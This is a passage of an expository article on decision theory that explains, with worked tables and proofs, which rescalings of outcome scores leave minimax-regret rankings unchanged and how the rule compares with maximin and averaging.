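# How rescaling outcome scores affects minimax-regret choices

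## How minimax regret picks an option

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when the decision-maker has no probabilities for how the world might turn out. For each option, the rule takes the largest amount by which that option could fall short of the best one available, then selects the option for which this amount is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 as a milder alternative to a rule Abraham Wald had published the year before. Researchers have since applied it to problems such as choosing medical treatments and deciding how high to build a dike.

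Minimax regret needs a numerical score for each outcome, and there is usually more than one defensible way to assign these scores. Two people can rank the outcomes identically and still score them differently. Depending on how their scores differ, minimax regret may pick the same option for both people or a different option for each.

### The rule

An *option* is something the decision-maker can choose, and the *menu* is the set of options being compared. A *state* is a way the world might be that the decision-maker does not control. Choosing an option in a given state produces an *outcome*, and a *score* is any number assigned to that outcome, by any method. We write u(a, s) for the score of option a in state s. A decision problem is a table of these scores, with a row for each option and a column for each state.

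Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, illustrate several decision rules with a table of just four numbers. Here it is, with the names A and B for their two options:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 10 |

Puppe and Schlag treat these numbers as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are scores derived from a person's preferences between lotteries. The arithmetic is the same however the numbers were obtained.

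The *regret* of an option in a state is the best score in that column minus the option's own score:

r(a, s) = [largest u(a′, s) over all options a′] − u(a, s)

In state 1, B has the best score, 1, so A's regret is 1 and B's is 0. In state 2, A has the best score, 20, so A's regret is 0 and B's is 20 − 10 = 10. An option's *maximum regret*, R(a), is its largest regret over all the states.

| | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Maximum regret |
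|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Minimax regret chooses A, whose maximum regret is 1 against B's 10.

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, calls regret "loss", partly because the word "regret" suggests an emotion and could mislead readers into thinking that the person must eventually find out how much better they might have done. By definition, someone who chooses B in state 2 has a regret of 10 even if nobody ever learns what A would have brought.

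Savage also allowed the decision-maker to randomise. In this table, choosing A with probability 10/11 and B with probability 1/11 gives an expected regret of 10/11 in both states, slightly below A's maximum of 1. Later comparisons assume the decision-maker does not randomise, unless stated otherwise.

### Two rival rules on the same table

Wald's rule, now usually called *maximin*, picks the option whose worst score is highest. A's worst score is 0 and B's is 1, so maximin picks B. The scores in state 2 don't affect this choice, even though the two options differ most there, so maximin would still pick B if A's 20 were raised to 20,000.

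The other comparison rule is the *equal-weight average*, or Laplace rule, which treats every state as equally likely and picks the option with the highest mean score. A averages (0 + 20)/2 = 10 and B averages (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, so this rule picks A, as minimax regret does.

That agreement is a feature of this table and not of the two rules. Doss-Gollin (2026), in *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a university lecture on planning for climate risk, compares three dike heights under three amounts of sea-level rise. The scores are net benefits in millions of dollars:

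| | Low rise | Medium rise | High rise | Worst score | Average | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dike | 9 | 2 | −6 | −6 | 1.7 | 14 |
| Medium dike | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 7 |
| High dike | −2 | 3 | 8 | −2 | 3.0 | 11 |

Here minimax regret and maximin both pick the medium dike, while averaging picks the high one. So minimax regret differs from both of the other rules.

A well-known weakness of the equal-weight average is that its ranking depends on how finely someone divides the states. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives a table in which splitting one state into two identical copies reverses the ranking. The same thing happens in the running table if state 1 is divided into eleven sub-states, each with scores of 0 for A and 1 for B. A then averages 20/12 and B averages 21/12, so the rule switches to B, although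 nothing about the world or the outcomes has changed. Such splitting doesn't affect maximin or minimax regret, because a duplicate column has the same scores and regrets as the original and so leaves every minimum and maximum unchanged.

Gustafsson does not consider this decisive against the average. He proves that no rule can be immune to the splitting of states and also satisfy four other conditions he finds plausible. Minimax regret violates two of the four. Its ranking of two options can change when a third is added. It can also rate two options as equal when one is at least as good in every state and better in some. Savage dealt with the second defect by adding a principle that applies when several options tie on maximum regret. It discards any option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

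### Why Savage preferred regret to worst scores

Wald's defence of his own rule was modest. Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, quotes him as calling it reasonable, in general, for an experimenter who has no prior distribution, meaning no initial probabilities for the states. Savage, in a 1951 paper that Manski also quotes, called the rule "ultra-pessimistic". He objected that in some problems a person who follows it will act as if completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence is available.

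Savage's book illustrates the point with a person who owns a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder scores −1 whether or not it is sound. Using it scores 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective, because of the injury. Under maximin, the person replaces it, since −1 is a better worst case than −10. Suppose the person can also test the ladder for free, but the test has some chance of passing a defective one. Acting on the result then has an expected score below −1 when the ladder is defective, so replacing the ladder without regard to the test still has the best worst case. A person who follows maximin therefore discards the ladder unless the test is perfect, which Savage thought absurd on its face.

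Minimax regret can give a different answer on the same numbers when a test is available. Throwing the ladder away has a regret of 0 if it is defective and 2 if it is sound, while using it untested has regrets of 9 and 0. Without a test, minimax regret therefore also recommends throwing it away. If a test gives the wrong answer with probability e in either state, acting on its result has an expected regret of 9e if the ladder is defective and 2e if it is sound. The larger figure, 9e, is below 2 when the test errs less than two times in nine, and minimax regret then favors following the test over discarding the ladder untested.

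Manski works through a medical case with the same structure. A planner must choose between an established treatment with a known success rate and a new one whose success rate is unknown but which has been tested in a trial. As long as the new treatment might be worse, maximin assigns everybody to the old one, however many trial patients recover. If the new treatment could have any success rate, minimax regret comes close to the rule most people would use unprompted, which is to adopt the new treatment if its success rate in the trial exceeds the old one's known rate.

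Still, Savage did not think minimax regret should be accepted everywhere. He imagined being offered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and declining it have the same maximum regret, and if randomising is allowed, the rule recommends tossing a coin. Yet Savage expected his readers to regard a bet *against* obsolescence as a very sound investment. He thought the rule was most acceptable when the smallest achievable maximum regret is low compared with what the other serious options put at risk. Checking that condition requires comparing scores, so even the case for using the rule depends on the scores being meaningful.

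### What it means for a ranking to be invariant

Rescaling replaces the scores in a table with new ones, for example by doubling them or stretching the top of the scale. Minimax regret is *invariant* under a given kind of rescaling if the ranking of options by maximum regret stays the same, including ties, even if the regrets themselves change. Doubling every score in the running table changes the maximum regrets from 1 and 10 to 2 and 20, and A still ranks first.

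The definition of invariance covers every table. A kind of rescaling may preserve the ranking in one table and reverse it in another, so a single reversal refutes a claim of invariance. Establishing the claim requires a proof, because no number of examples with unchanged rankings can rule out a reversal elsewhere.

It also matters whether the claim is about the whole ranking or only about the option at the top. In the running table the distinction hardly arises, because with two options and no tie the top choice fixes the ranking. The dikes show the difference. Their order by maximum regret is medium (7), high (11), low (14). Suppose a second analyst agrees about the order of all nine outcomes but takes a grimmer view of the high dike under a low rise in sea level, and scores it −5.5 where Doss-Gollin has −2. The best score in that column is still 9, so the high dike's maximum regret becomes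 14.5, which puts it behind the low dike. The medium dike remains the choice, but the order below it has flipped. For someone who only has to build one dike this is immaterial. It matters a good deal if the medium dike turns out to be unaffordable and the planners reach for the runner-up, or if they publish the ranking as a league table. (Strictly, removing the medium dike from the menu would also call for a fresh calculation of the regrets.)

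### Three kinds of scale

Which rescalings should be harmless depends on how much information the numbers carry. The usual vocabulary for this comes from psychology. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed sorting scales by how their numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose.

On an *ordinal* scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, only the order of the numbers matters. Any renumbering that keeps harder minerals above softer ones is as good as the original, so the distance between two neighbouring grades has no meaning.

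An *interval* scale also fixes how differences compare. Temperature in Centigrade or Fahrenheit is a familiar example. Converting between the two means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. The steps from 10 to 20 degrees Centigrade and from 20 to 30 are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the three readings are 50, 68 and 86. The conversion does not preserve ratios, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50.

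A *ratio* scale, such as length, has a true zero. The only permitted change is to multiply every value by a positive number, as in converting inches to feet, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet.

Stevens drew from this the rule that researchers should use only statistics that do not change when they swap one legitimate set of numbers for another (*Statistics and Theory of Measurement*, 1996). He did not insist on it strictly. He conceded that psychologists routinely average ordinal scores and often get fruitful results, but he warned that such averages are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Researchers also cannot get a stronger scale just by declaring that they have one, because assuming a scale type for a quantity means making implicit empirical assumptions about it (Narens, 1981).

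The same test applies to decision rules. Maximin uses only which of two scores is greater, so an ordinal scale is enough, provided that one ordering covers the outcomes in all the states. Minimax regret subtracts one score from another within each state, then compares the results across states. In the running table, it picks A because the step from 0 to 1 is smaller than the step from 10 to 20. Does the rule need only the order of the outcomes, an interval scale, or a scale with a true zero?

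## Changes that never alter the ranking

Minimax regret needs slightly less than an interval scale. Its ranking stays the same when every score is multiplied by a positive number and a constant is added, as in converting Centigrade to Fahrenheit. The constant can differ from state to state, as long as the multiplier is the same in all of them. Outside a few trivial cases, any other change of scores will alter the ranking in at least one table.

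### One multiplier and a constant for each state

Suppose an analyst replaces every score u(a, s) with

u′(a, s) = k·u(a, s) + c(s)

Here k is a single positive number. The *state constant* c(s) can be any number, positive or negative, and may vary with the state. Whichever option had the best score in a state still has it after the change, so the new regret of option a is

r′(a, s) = [k·(best score in s) + c(s)] − [k·u(a, s) + c(s)] = k·r(a, s)

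The state constant cancels because it appears in both brackets. Each of an option's regrets becomes k times as large, so the largest does too, and R′(a) = k·R(a). Because k is positive, the ranking stays the same, including any ties.

Doubling every score in the running table (0 and 20 for A, 1 and 10 for B), then adding 100 in state 1 and subtracting 5 in state 2, gives:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Maximum regret |
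|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 35 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 102 | 15 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The scores look quite different, and state 1 is now the better state whichever option one chooses, but A's maximum regret is still a tenth of B's. That ratio is more informative than the figure of 20 because it does not depend on k.

The multiplier has to be the same in every state because it doesn't cancel out when regret is calculated. Multiplying only the scores in state 1 by more than 10 would raise A's maximum regret above B's, which is 10, and switch the choice to B.

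Adding a constant to every option's score in one state can change the maximin choice, but not the minimax-regret choice. If A scores 0 in state 1 and 20 in state 2, while B scores 1 and 10, maximin selects B because its worst score is higher. Adding 100 to both scores in state 1 makes state 2 the worst state for each option, with scores of 20 for A and 10 for B, so maximin now selects A. The maximum regrets are still 1 for A and 10 for B, because the differences between the options within each state haven't changed.

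### The shift has to reach every outcome

The proof assumes that the analyst adds c(s) to every score in the column, and it is easy to miss one. Liron (2016), in *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, describes a person who scores vanilla at 3 and chocolate at 8, and so prefers a 50% chance of chocolate, worth 4 on average, to vanilla for certain. Adding 4 to both scores should not change this preference, but vanilla is now worth 7 and the 50% chance of chocolate seems to be worth only 6.

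Readers who replied to the post found the mistake. The gamble has a third outcome, getting neither flavour, whose score of 0 nobody wrote down. That score should have gone up to 4 with the others. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, which still beats 7.

Adding a constant to the scores in a state can reverse a minimax-regret choice if the analyst skips a blank cell that stands for 0. Suppose A's score in state 1 was left blank because nothing happens there. An analyst who adds 10 to the recorded scores in that state raises B's score from 1 to 11 but leaves A's at 0. A's regret in state 1 rises from 1 to 11, while B's maximum regret is still 10, so the rule now picks B. Multiplying the scores doesn't cause this error, because any multiple of 0 is 0.

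### Why no other change is always safe

Perhaps some less obvious change would also preserve every ranking. To find out, let an increasing function f_s act on the scores in each state s, so that u(a, s) becomes f_s(u(a, s)). The functions may bend, and they may differ between states. Take any two scores x and y and any positive amount d, and consider two options, P and Q:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
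|---|---|---|
| P | x | y + d |
| Q | x + d | y |

P falls short by d in state 1 and Q falls short by d in state 2, so they tie. (If there are other states, give P and Q equal scores in each of them.) A change that never alters a ranking must preserve this tie, which means that

f_1(x + d) − f_1(x) = f_2(y + d) − f_2(y) for all x, y and d > 0

The left side doesn't involve y and the right side doesn't involve x, so neither side depends on x or y. Raising an old score by d must therefore raise the new score by the same amount in both states, wherever on the scale the rise begins. We call that amount g(d).

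A rise of d followed by a rise of e is a rise of d + e, so g(d + e) = g(d) + g(e). It follows that g(q) = q·g(1) for every positive fraction q. For example, g(2) is twice g(1), and g(½) is half of g(1). The same formula holds for irrational amounts because the functions are increasing. For instance, g(√2) lies between g(1.41) and g(1.42), and closer fractions on either side of √2 narrow that range as far as needed. So g(d) = k·d for every d, where k = g(1) is positive. Both functions are therefore straight lines with slope k, and only the constants c(1) and c(2) can differ. Pairing state 1 with each of the remaining states shows that their functions also have slope k.

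In some simple problems, any increasing function preserves the ranking. With a single state, this is because minimax regret just ranks options by score. It is also true when outcomes have only two levels, such as success and failure, as long as the same function is used in every state. A straight line passes through any two points, so on those two levels the function is equivalent to a positive affine transformation.

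Nonlinear changes can also preserve every ranking when the scale is coarse and its steps are unequal. Suppose the only possible scores are 0, 1 and 3, so every regret is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Moving the top score from 3 to 4 changes these regrets to 0, 1, 3 and 4. Their order stays the same, so no ranking can change. The proof requires equal differences at different places on the scale, which exist if scores can be any number.

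### Expected utility permits the same changes

Expected utility shares minimax regret's insensitivity to state constants, so this property is no reason to prefer minimax regret to expected utility, even though maximin lacks it. If each state has a fixed probability p(s), the change multiplies every option's average score by k and adds the average of the state constants. That average is the same for every option, so the ranking stays the same. With equal weights, adding 100 in state 1 raises the averages from 10 and 5.5 to 60 and 55.5, and A still leads by 4.5.

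Tewolde and Conitzer (2024), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, proved a counterpart of the converse for expected utility in games. In a game, the other players' choices take the place of the states, and a player's best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff, given how likely those choices are. Tewolde and Conitzer allowed a separate function for every cell of the payoff table, for instance a fifth power in one cell and an exponential in the next. They found that the only such transformations that preserve best responses in every game multiply all of a player's payoffs by one positive number and add a constant that can differ for each combination of the opponents' choices. They also point out that more transformations may qualify within a restricted class of games, much as the coarse scale above allowed an extra one.

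When the probabilities of the states are fixed, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected score. Lim and Park (2026) explain why in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*. An option's expected regret is the expected value of the best score in each state minus the option's own expected score, and the first term is the same for every option. Minimax regret differs from expected utility because it uses an option's largest regret rather than an average.

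Rules that share this invariance can still rank options differently. Expected utility ranks B above A if state 2 has a probability below 1/11, because B's advantage of 1 in state 1 then outweighs A's advantage of 10 in state 2. Another rule with the same invariance is *maximin joy*, which Puppe and Schlag study alongside minimax regret. It measures how far each score lies above the worst score in its column and selects the option with the largest minimum margin. In the running table, each option has the worst score in one state, so both have a minimum margin of 0 and tie.

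| Rule | Running table | After adding 100 in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | A | A |
| Equal-weight average | A | A |
| Expected utility, with probability 1/20 for state 2 | B | B |
| Maximin joy | Tie | Tie |
| Maximin | B | A |

### Should a bonus matter?

In *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, John Milnor (1951) studied decision rules through the axioms they satisfy. The version published in 1954 used an axiom called *column linearity*, which a rule satisfies if adding a constant to every score in one state's column never changes its ranking of the options.

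TU Delft's lecture *Games Against Nature* (2010) uses the name "bonus invariance" for the principle that adding the same bonus or penalty to every option's score in a given state should not change the choice. Maximin violates this principle, as does Leonid Hurwicz's rule, which ranks options by a weighted average of their best and worst scores.

An example from Puppe and Schlag makes minimax regret look sensible. A firm has to set a price of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 without knowing which of these its rival will charge. The product costs 1 to supply, and the only customer will pay up to 4 and buys from the cheaper firm. Under minimax regret, the firm charges 3. Its largest possible regret is then half a unit of profit, which occurs if the rival charges 2, because matching that price would have given the firm an even chance of earning 1. Maximin ranks prices of 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally, because the firm's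 worst profit at each is 0.

Suppose the firm also owns a contract that pays it 1 whenever the rival charges 2 or less. The payment doesn't depend on the firm's own price, so the regrets don't change and 3 is still the minimax-regret choice. But maximin now rules out prices of 1 and 4, because the firm could still end up with nothing at those prices, while at 2 or 3 it is sure of at least 1. It seems odd that a side contract should affect which price the firm chooses.

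Still, a cautious person may think that a bonus *should* matter. In the running table, state 1 is the bad state under either option, and B does better in it. A bonus of 100 in state 1 makes state 2 the bad one, where A does better. Someone who cares most about being helped when things are bad could understandably want to switch from B to A, but column linearity forbids it. A defender of the axiom can reply that the scores should already reflect how much a small improvement is worth to someone who is badly off. If they do, giving extra weight to the bad state counts the same concern twice.

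The bonus example also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that each extra unit of profit adds equally to its score. For a person who values extra money less the more they already have, a cash bonus in state 1 would shrink the difference between the scores of A and B in that state. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of curved rescaling.

The TU Delft lecturer gives column linearity less weight than *row adjunction*, another of Milnor's principles, under which adding a new option must not reorder the existing ones. Minimax regret violates row adjunction, and the lecturer prefers the equal-weight average, which satisfies both principles. Puppe and Schlag write that column linearity has "little intuitive appeal". They also had a technical reason to avoid it, since the entries in their tables are outcomes, or lotteries over outcomes, to which a number such as 100 can't be added.

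### The axioms that single out minimax regret

Puppe and Schlag replace column linearity with an axiom they call *independence*, following the statistician Herman Chernoff. Suppose the decision-maker's choice will count only with probability α. Otherwise they will get something that depends on the state but not on what they chose. Independence requires them to rank the options as they would if the choice were certain to count. Puppe and Schlag suggest reading this as consistency over time, since it should not matter whether the decision-maker chooses before or after learning that the choice counts.

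If b(s) is the score of what happens when the choice doesn't count, the mixture gives each option a score of α·u(a, s) + (1 − α)·b(s). This again has the form k·u(a, s) + c(s), with k = α and c(s) = (1 − α)·b(s), so minimax regret satisfies independence.

Anyone who accepts independence must also accept column linearity, provided that outcomes with the required scores exist. If a coin flip determines whether the scores come from the running table or from a fixed row scoring 100 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, A scores 50 and 10, and B scores 50.5 and 5. The scores are the same if the coin flip is between a row of zeros and the running table with 100 added in state 1. By independence, the options in each table have the same ranking as in this shared mixture, so the ranking must be the same in both tables.

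Puppe and Schlag prove that minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies independence together with seven other axioms. They assume that the scores are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and that the ranges of possible scores in different states overlap. The other seven are:

- *Ordering.* The ranking covers every pair of options and contains no cycles.
- *Symmetry.* Relabelling the options or the states changes nothing. *Maximin Safety* (2015), a paper on a related rule, explains this as the idea that no state can count as more or less likely than another.
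- *Domination.* An option that is strictly better than another in every state ranks above it.
- *Continuity.* If one option ranks at least as high as another while the scores gradually approach some final values, it also does so at the final values.
- *Column duplication.* Adding an exact copy of a state changes nothing.
- *Convexity.* If two options tie, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either.
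- *Independence of never-uniquely-best alternatives.* A new option doesn't reorder the others if, in each state, some existing option is at least as good as the new one.

The last of these is a weaker form of row adjunction. If we add an option C to the running table with scores of 1 and 5, the best score in each state stays the same, so the regrets of A and B don't change. If C scores 12 and 0 instead, the best score in state 1 rises to 12. A's maximum regret is then 12 and B's is 11, so B moves ahead of A. The axiom permits this reversal because C is now the only best option in state 1.

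The proof works by turning the problem into one about worst scores. In the running table the best scores in the two columns are 1 and 20. Let a coin decide between this table and a fixed row scoring 20 in state 1 and 1 in state 2:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10.5 |
| B | 10.5 | 5.5 |

Now the best score is 10.5 in both columns. By independence, the ranking is the same as before. An option's regret in any state is now 10.5 minus its score, so the option with the highest worst score has the smallest maximum regret. That option is A, whose worst score is 10, compared with 5.5 for B. We still have to show that the other axioms force a ranking by worst score in any table with equal column maxima. For this, Puppe and Schlag follow Milnor's proof for maximin, which has three steps.

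1. *The order of an option's scores doesn't matter.* Add to the menu every rearrangement of each option's scores across the states. None of the new options exceeds the common maximum anywhere, so they don't disturb the ranking, and by symmetry each option ties with its own rearrangements. This would have failed in the original table, where moving A's 20 into state 1 would have created a new best score there.

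2. *Only an option's worst and best scores matter.* Call them m and M. The rows (m, M) and (M, m) tie, by step 1. Duplicating the first state shows that (m, m, M) ties with (M, M, m), which is a rearrangement of (m, M, M). Domination and continuity prevent a row whose middle score lies between m and M from ranking above the higher of these rows or below the lower one. Since those two tie, the middle score has no effect.

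3. *The best score doesn't matter either.* The rows (m, m, M) and (m, M, m) tie. A coin toss between them gives (m, h, h), where h is halfway between m and M, and by convexity this is at least as good as either. It can't be better, because by step 2 both of them tie with (m, M, M), whose scores are at least as high everywhere. So lowering the best score from M to h costs nothing. Repeating this brings the best score as close to m as one likes, and continuity does the rest.

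With only the worst scores left, domination puts the option with the higher one first.

The axioms also distinguish minimax regret from its rivals. Of the eight axioms, maximin violates only independence, and maximin joy violates only the one about never-uniquely-best alternatives. The equal-weight average violates only column duplication, as splitting a state showed. Minimax regret and the average both satisfy independence, so that axiom gives no reason to prefer either. Someone choosing between them has to decide whether describing a state more finely should be allowed to change the choice, and how much they mind that new options can reorder old ones under minimax regret, which never happens under the average.

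Jörg Stoye has characterised minimax regret with a similar set of axioms. According to *Maximin Safety*, they include symmetry and a version of independence that minimax regret satisfies and maximin does not. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, compares several such systems and takes a more favourable view of letting new options reorder existing ones. He treats this behaviour as the way to identify *ambiguity*, the condition of a person who lacks definite probabilities.

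### Randomised choices

The theorem also covers randomised choices. If someone picks A with probability p, their expected regret is p in state 1 and 10(1 − p) in state 2. Raising p increases the first and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at p = 10/11, the mixture mentioned earlier. A permitted change multiplies both regrets by the same k, so they are still equal at p = 10/11.

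A multiplier applied to only one state would not cancel. If an analyst doubled the scores in state 1 alone, the condition would become 2p = 10(1 − p), and p would fall to 5/6. Without randomisation, the analyst would still choose A until the multiplier reached 10, so the randomised choice is more sensitive to this rescaling.

Under maximin, adding a constant to every score in one state can change the randomised answer completely. In the running table, a mixture that chooses A with probability p has an expected score of 1 − p in state 1 and 10 + 10p in state 2. State 1 is always worse, so the best p is 0 and maximin picks B outright. Adding 100 to the scores in state 1 makes state 2 always worse, so the best p becomes 1 and maximin picks A outright.

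Lim and Park describe the standard way to find such solutions, which is to imagine a game against Nature. The decision-maker picks a mixture of options, and Nature picks the state probabilities that are worst for the decision-maker. An optimal mixture also maximises expected score under Nature's probabilities. For minimax regret in the running table, these probabilities are 10/11 for state 1 and 1/11 for state 2, which give A and B the same expected score, 20/11. The permitted changes do not alter these probabilities. Under maximin, Nature makes state 1 certain in the original table but state 2 certain after the bonus. Lim and Park stress that such worst-case probabilities come from the decision problem and depend on which options are available, so they need not match the decision-maker's beliefs.

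## Changes that keep the order but alter the distances

People can often rank outcomes without a firm view of the distances between them. For instance, a severity scale from "minor" to "catastrophic" harm does not show which step is largest. We can replace the scores on such an ordinal scale with any increasing function of them. We call this an *order-preserving transformation*, and we assume for now that the same function applies in every state. Unless the function is a straight line, it can change the minimax-regret choice.

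### Logarithms and ranks

In the running table, A scores 0 and 20 in the two states and B scores 1 and 10. Suppose an analyst replaces every score x with the natural logarithm of 1 + x, which compresses the top of the scale:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3.045 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.693 | 2.398 | 0 | 0.647 | 0.647 |

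Minimax regret now picks B, although the order of the four outcomes hasn't changed. If the decision-maker can randomise, the probability of choosing A falls from 10/11, or about 91%, to 0.647/(0.693 + 0.647), or about 48%.

The result is close, and a slightly gentler curve would have favored A. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, use the utility function ln(1 + x/γ) for sums of money, where γ loosely represents what the person already has. With this function, A and B tie when γ is 10/9. A person with γ = 1 chooses B, as in the table. A richer person with γ = 2 chooses A, because the maximum regrets are then 0.405 for A and 0.606 for B. Both people rank the sums in the same order, from 20 down to 10, 1 and 0. The choice can also change between root functions. Square roots favor A, with maximum regrets of 1 for A and 1.31 for B, while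 cube roots favor B because they reduce its maximum regret to 0.56 and leave A's at 1.

Ranks make every step on the scale the same size, so an analyst who uses them to avoid choosing a curve is still choosing the distances between outcomes. Numbering the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3 from worst to best gives A scores of 0 and 3 and B scores of 1 and 2. Both options have a maximum regret of 1, so they tie.

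All these results depend on two distances. A's maximum regret is the gap between the outcomes originally scored 0 and 1, and B's is the gap between those scored 10 and 20. The minimax-regret choice is the option with the smaller gap, and the order of the outcomes doesn't determine which gap is smaller. The gap between 1 and 10 doesn't affect the choice, even if an analyst makes it a thousand times larger.

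### Rules that need only the order

Maximin uses only the order of the outcomes, so applying the same order-preserving transformation to every outcome cannot change its ranking. B's worst outcome is better than A's whether the two are scored 1 and 0 or 0.693 and 0.

Few other rules have this property. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, review the ways of combining several ordinal scores into one so that comparisons don't depend on the numbering. If the combined score treats all its inputs alike and never falls when one of them rises, it must compare options by a fixed position in their sorted scores, such as the lowest, second lowest or median, unless it rates everything equal. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) includes the same result. With two states, the only positions are the lowest score and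 the highest.

This theorem does not cover minimax regret, because an option's regret depends on the other options as well as on its own scores. It does cover the equal-weight average, which can rank options differently after a rescaling that keeps the scores in order. In an example from Marichal and Mesiar, the pair (3, 5) averages 4 and the pair (1, 8) averages 4.5. If we renumber the levels 1, 3, 5 and 8 as 1, 4, 7 and 8, the averages become 5.5 and 4.5, and the first pair moves ahead.

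Minimax regret reverses on the same numbers. If the two pairs are the rows of a table, their maximum regrets are 3 and 2 before the renumbering and 1 and 3 after it. In fact, minimax regret and the equal-weight average agree in every table with two options and two states. Let P score p₁ and p₂, let Q score q₁ and q₂, and suppose that P is better in state 1 and Q in state 2. P's maximum regret is q₂ − p₂ and Q's is p₁ − q₁. P therefore has the smaller maximum regret when

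q₂ − p₂ < p₁ − q₁, or equivalently q₁ + q₂ < p₁ + p₂

The second inequality means that P has the higher average. (If one option is at least as good in both states and better in one, both rules favour it.) So in a table this small, anyone who rejects averaging because it depends on distances has the same reason to reject minimax regret.

The agreement does not hold for larger tables. With two options and many states, minimax regret compares the largest advantage each option has over the other. In effect, it gives equal weight to the two states where those advantages occur and ignores the rest.

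With three options, there may be no set of probabilities for which the minimax-regret choice has the highest expected score. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives an example in response to the claim that minimax rules are likely to resemble an equal-weight average because they treat all scenarios equally. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) in two states. Minimax regret chooses the third because its maximum regret is 6, against 10 for each of the others. But one of the first two always has an expected score of at least 5, whatever the probabilities of the two states, while the third scores 4. Randomising removes the conflict, because tossing a coin between the first two options gives an expected regret of 5 in each state, which is lower than the third option's 6.

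### A scale with three levels

When there are only three outcome levels, the whole question of distance comes down to one number. Since shifting or stretching the whole scale is harmless, we can set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. The middle outcome then has some score t between them. Suppose a risky option gives 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while a safe option gives t in both:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Maximum regret |
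|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1 | 0 | t |
| Safe | t | t | 1 − t |

Minimax regret picks the safe option exactly when t is greater than one half, meaning the middle outcome is closer to the best than to the worst. Maximin picks it for every t above 0.

A similar threshold appears in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024). The planner knows how well off people are under the status quo and which of them would prefer a proposed policy, but not how much they would gain or lose. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, the status quo gives everyone t, and a share v of the population votes for the policy. At best, the policy would raise its supporters to 1 and barely harm its opponents, so keeping the status quo has a maximum regret of v(1 − t). At worst, its supporters would gain almost nothing and its opponents would fall to 0, so adopting it has a maximum regret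 of t(1 − v). A planner using minimax regret therefore adopts the policy when v exceeds t, while one using maximin keeps the status quo however people vote. If 55% vote in favour, the minimax-regret planner adopts the policy when t is 0.5 but rejects it when t is 0.6.

Sometimes a decision-maker knows only a range for t. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes a method for a computer system that has only partial information about its user's utility function. The system finds each decision's largest regret under any utility function that fits what it knows, then picks the decision whose largest regret is smallest. On the three-level scale, if t lies between 0.4 and 0.7, the safe option's regret could be as high as 0.6 and the risky option's as high as 0.7, so the method picks the safe option.

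This method gives no guidance if t could be anywhere between 0 and 1, because both regrets can then get arbitrarily close to 1. It also needs a common unit for all the candidate functions, because doubling one of them would double the regrets it produces without changing the preferences it describes. Here, fixing the ends of the scale at 0 and 1 provides that unit.

### When every increasing scoring gives the same answer

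In some tables, the order of the outcomes alone determines the ranking. If B scored 0 instead of 10 in state 2 of the running table, it would fall short of A by the distance from 0 to 20, while A would still fall short of B by the distance from 0 to 1. The range from 0 to 20 includes the range from 0 to 1, so A has the smaller maximum regret under every increasing scoring.

We can turn this observation into an exact test for tables of any size. List the distinct outcome levels in the table from worst to best, and call the distance between two neighbouring levels a *gap*. An option's regret in a state is the sum of the gaps between its own level and the best level in that state. We call this unbroken series of gaps a *run*. In a state where the option is the best one available, its run is empty. The test is as follows:

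*Option a has no larger maximum regret than option b under every increasing scoring exactly when each run of a lies inside some run of b.*

Every gap is positive, so a run that lies inside another can't have a larger total, whatever the sizes of the gaps. So if each of a's runs lies inside one of b's, none of a's regrets can exceed b's maximum regret.

For the other direction, suppose that a has a run that doesn't lie inside any run of b. We need to find a scoring under which a has the larger maximum regret. Let the run contain m of the table's n gaps. Make each of those m gaps 1/m long, and give every other gap a tiny length ε. The run then has a total of 1, so a's maximum regret is at least 1. Every run of b misses at least one of the m gaps, so its total is at most

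(m − 1)/m + (n − m)ε

This is less than 1 if ε is small enough, so b has the smaller maximum regret.

A similar argument shows that option a has a strictly smaller maximum regret than b under every increasing scoring exactly when each run of a lies inside a longer run of b.

In the running table, A's only non-empty run goes from 0 to 1 and B's from 10 to 20. Neither contains the other, so either option can win, as the logarithm showed. The dikes from Doss-Gollin's lecture are more interesting. Each run below starts at the dike's own score, in millions of dollars, and ends at the best score for that amount of sea-level rise:

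| | Low rise | Medium rise | High rise |
|---|---|---|---|
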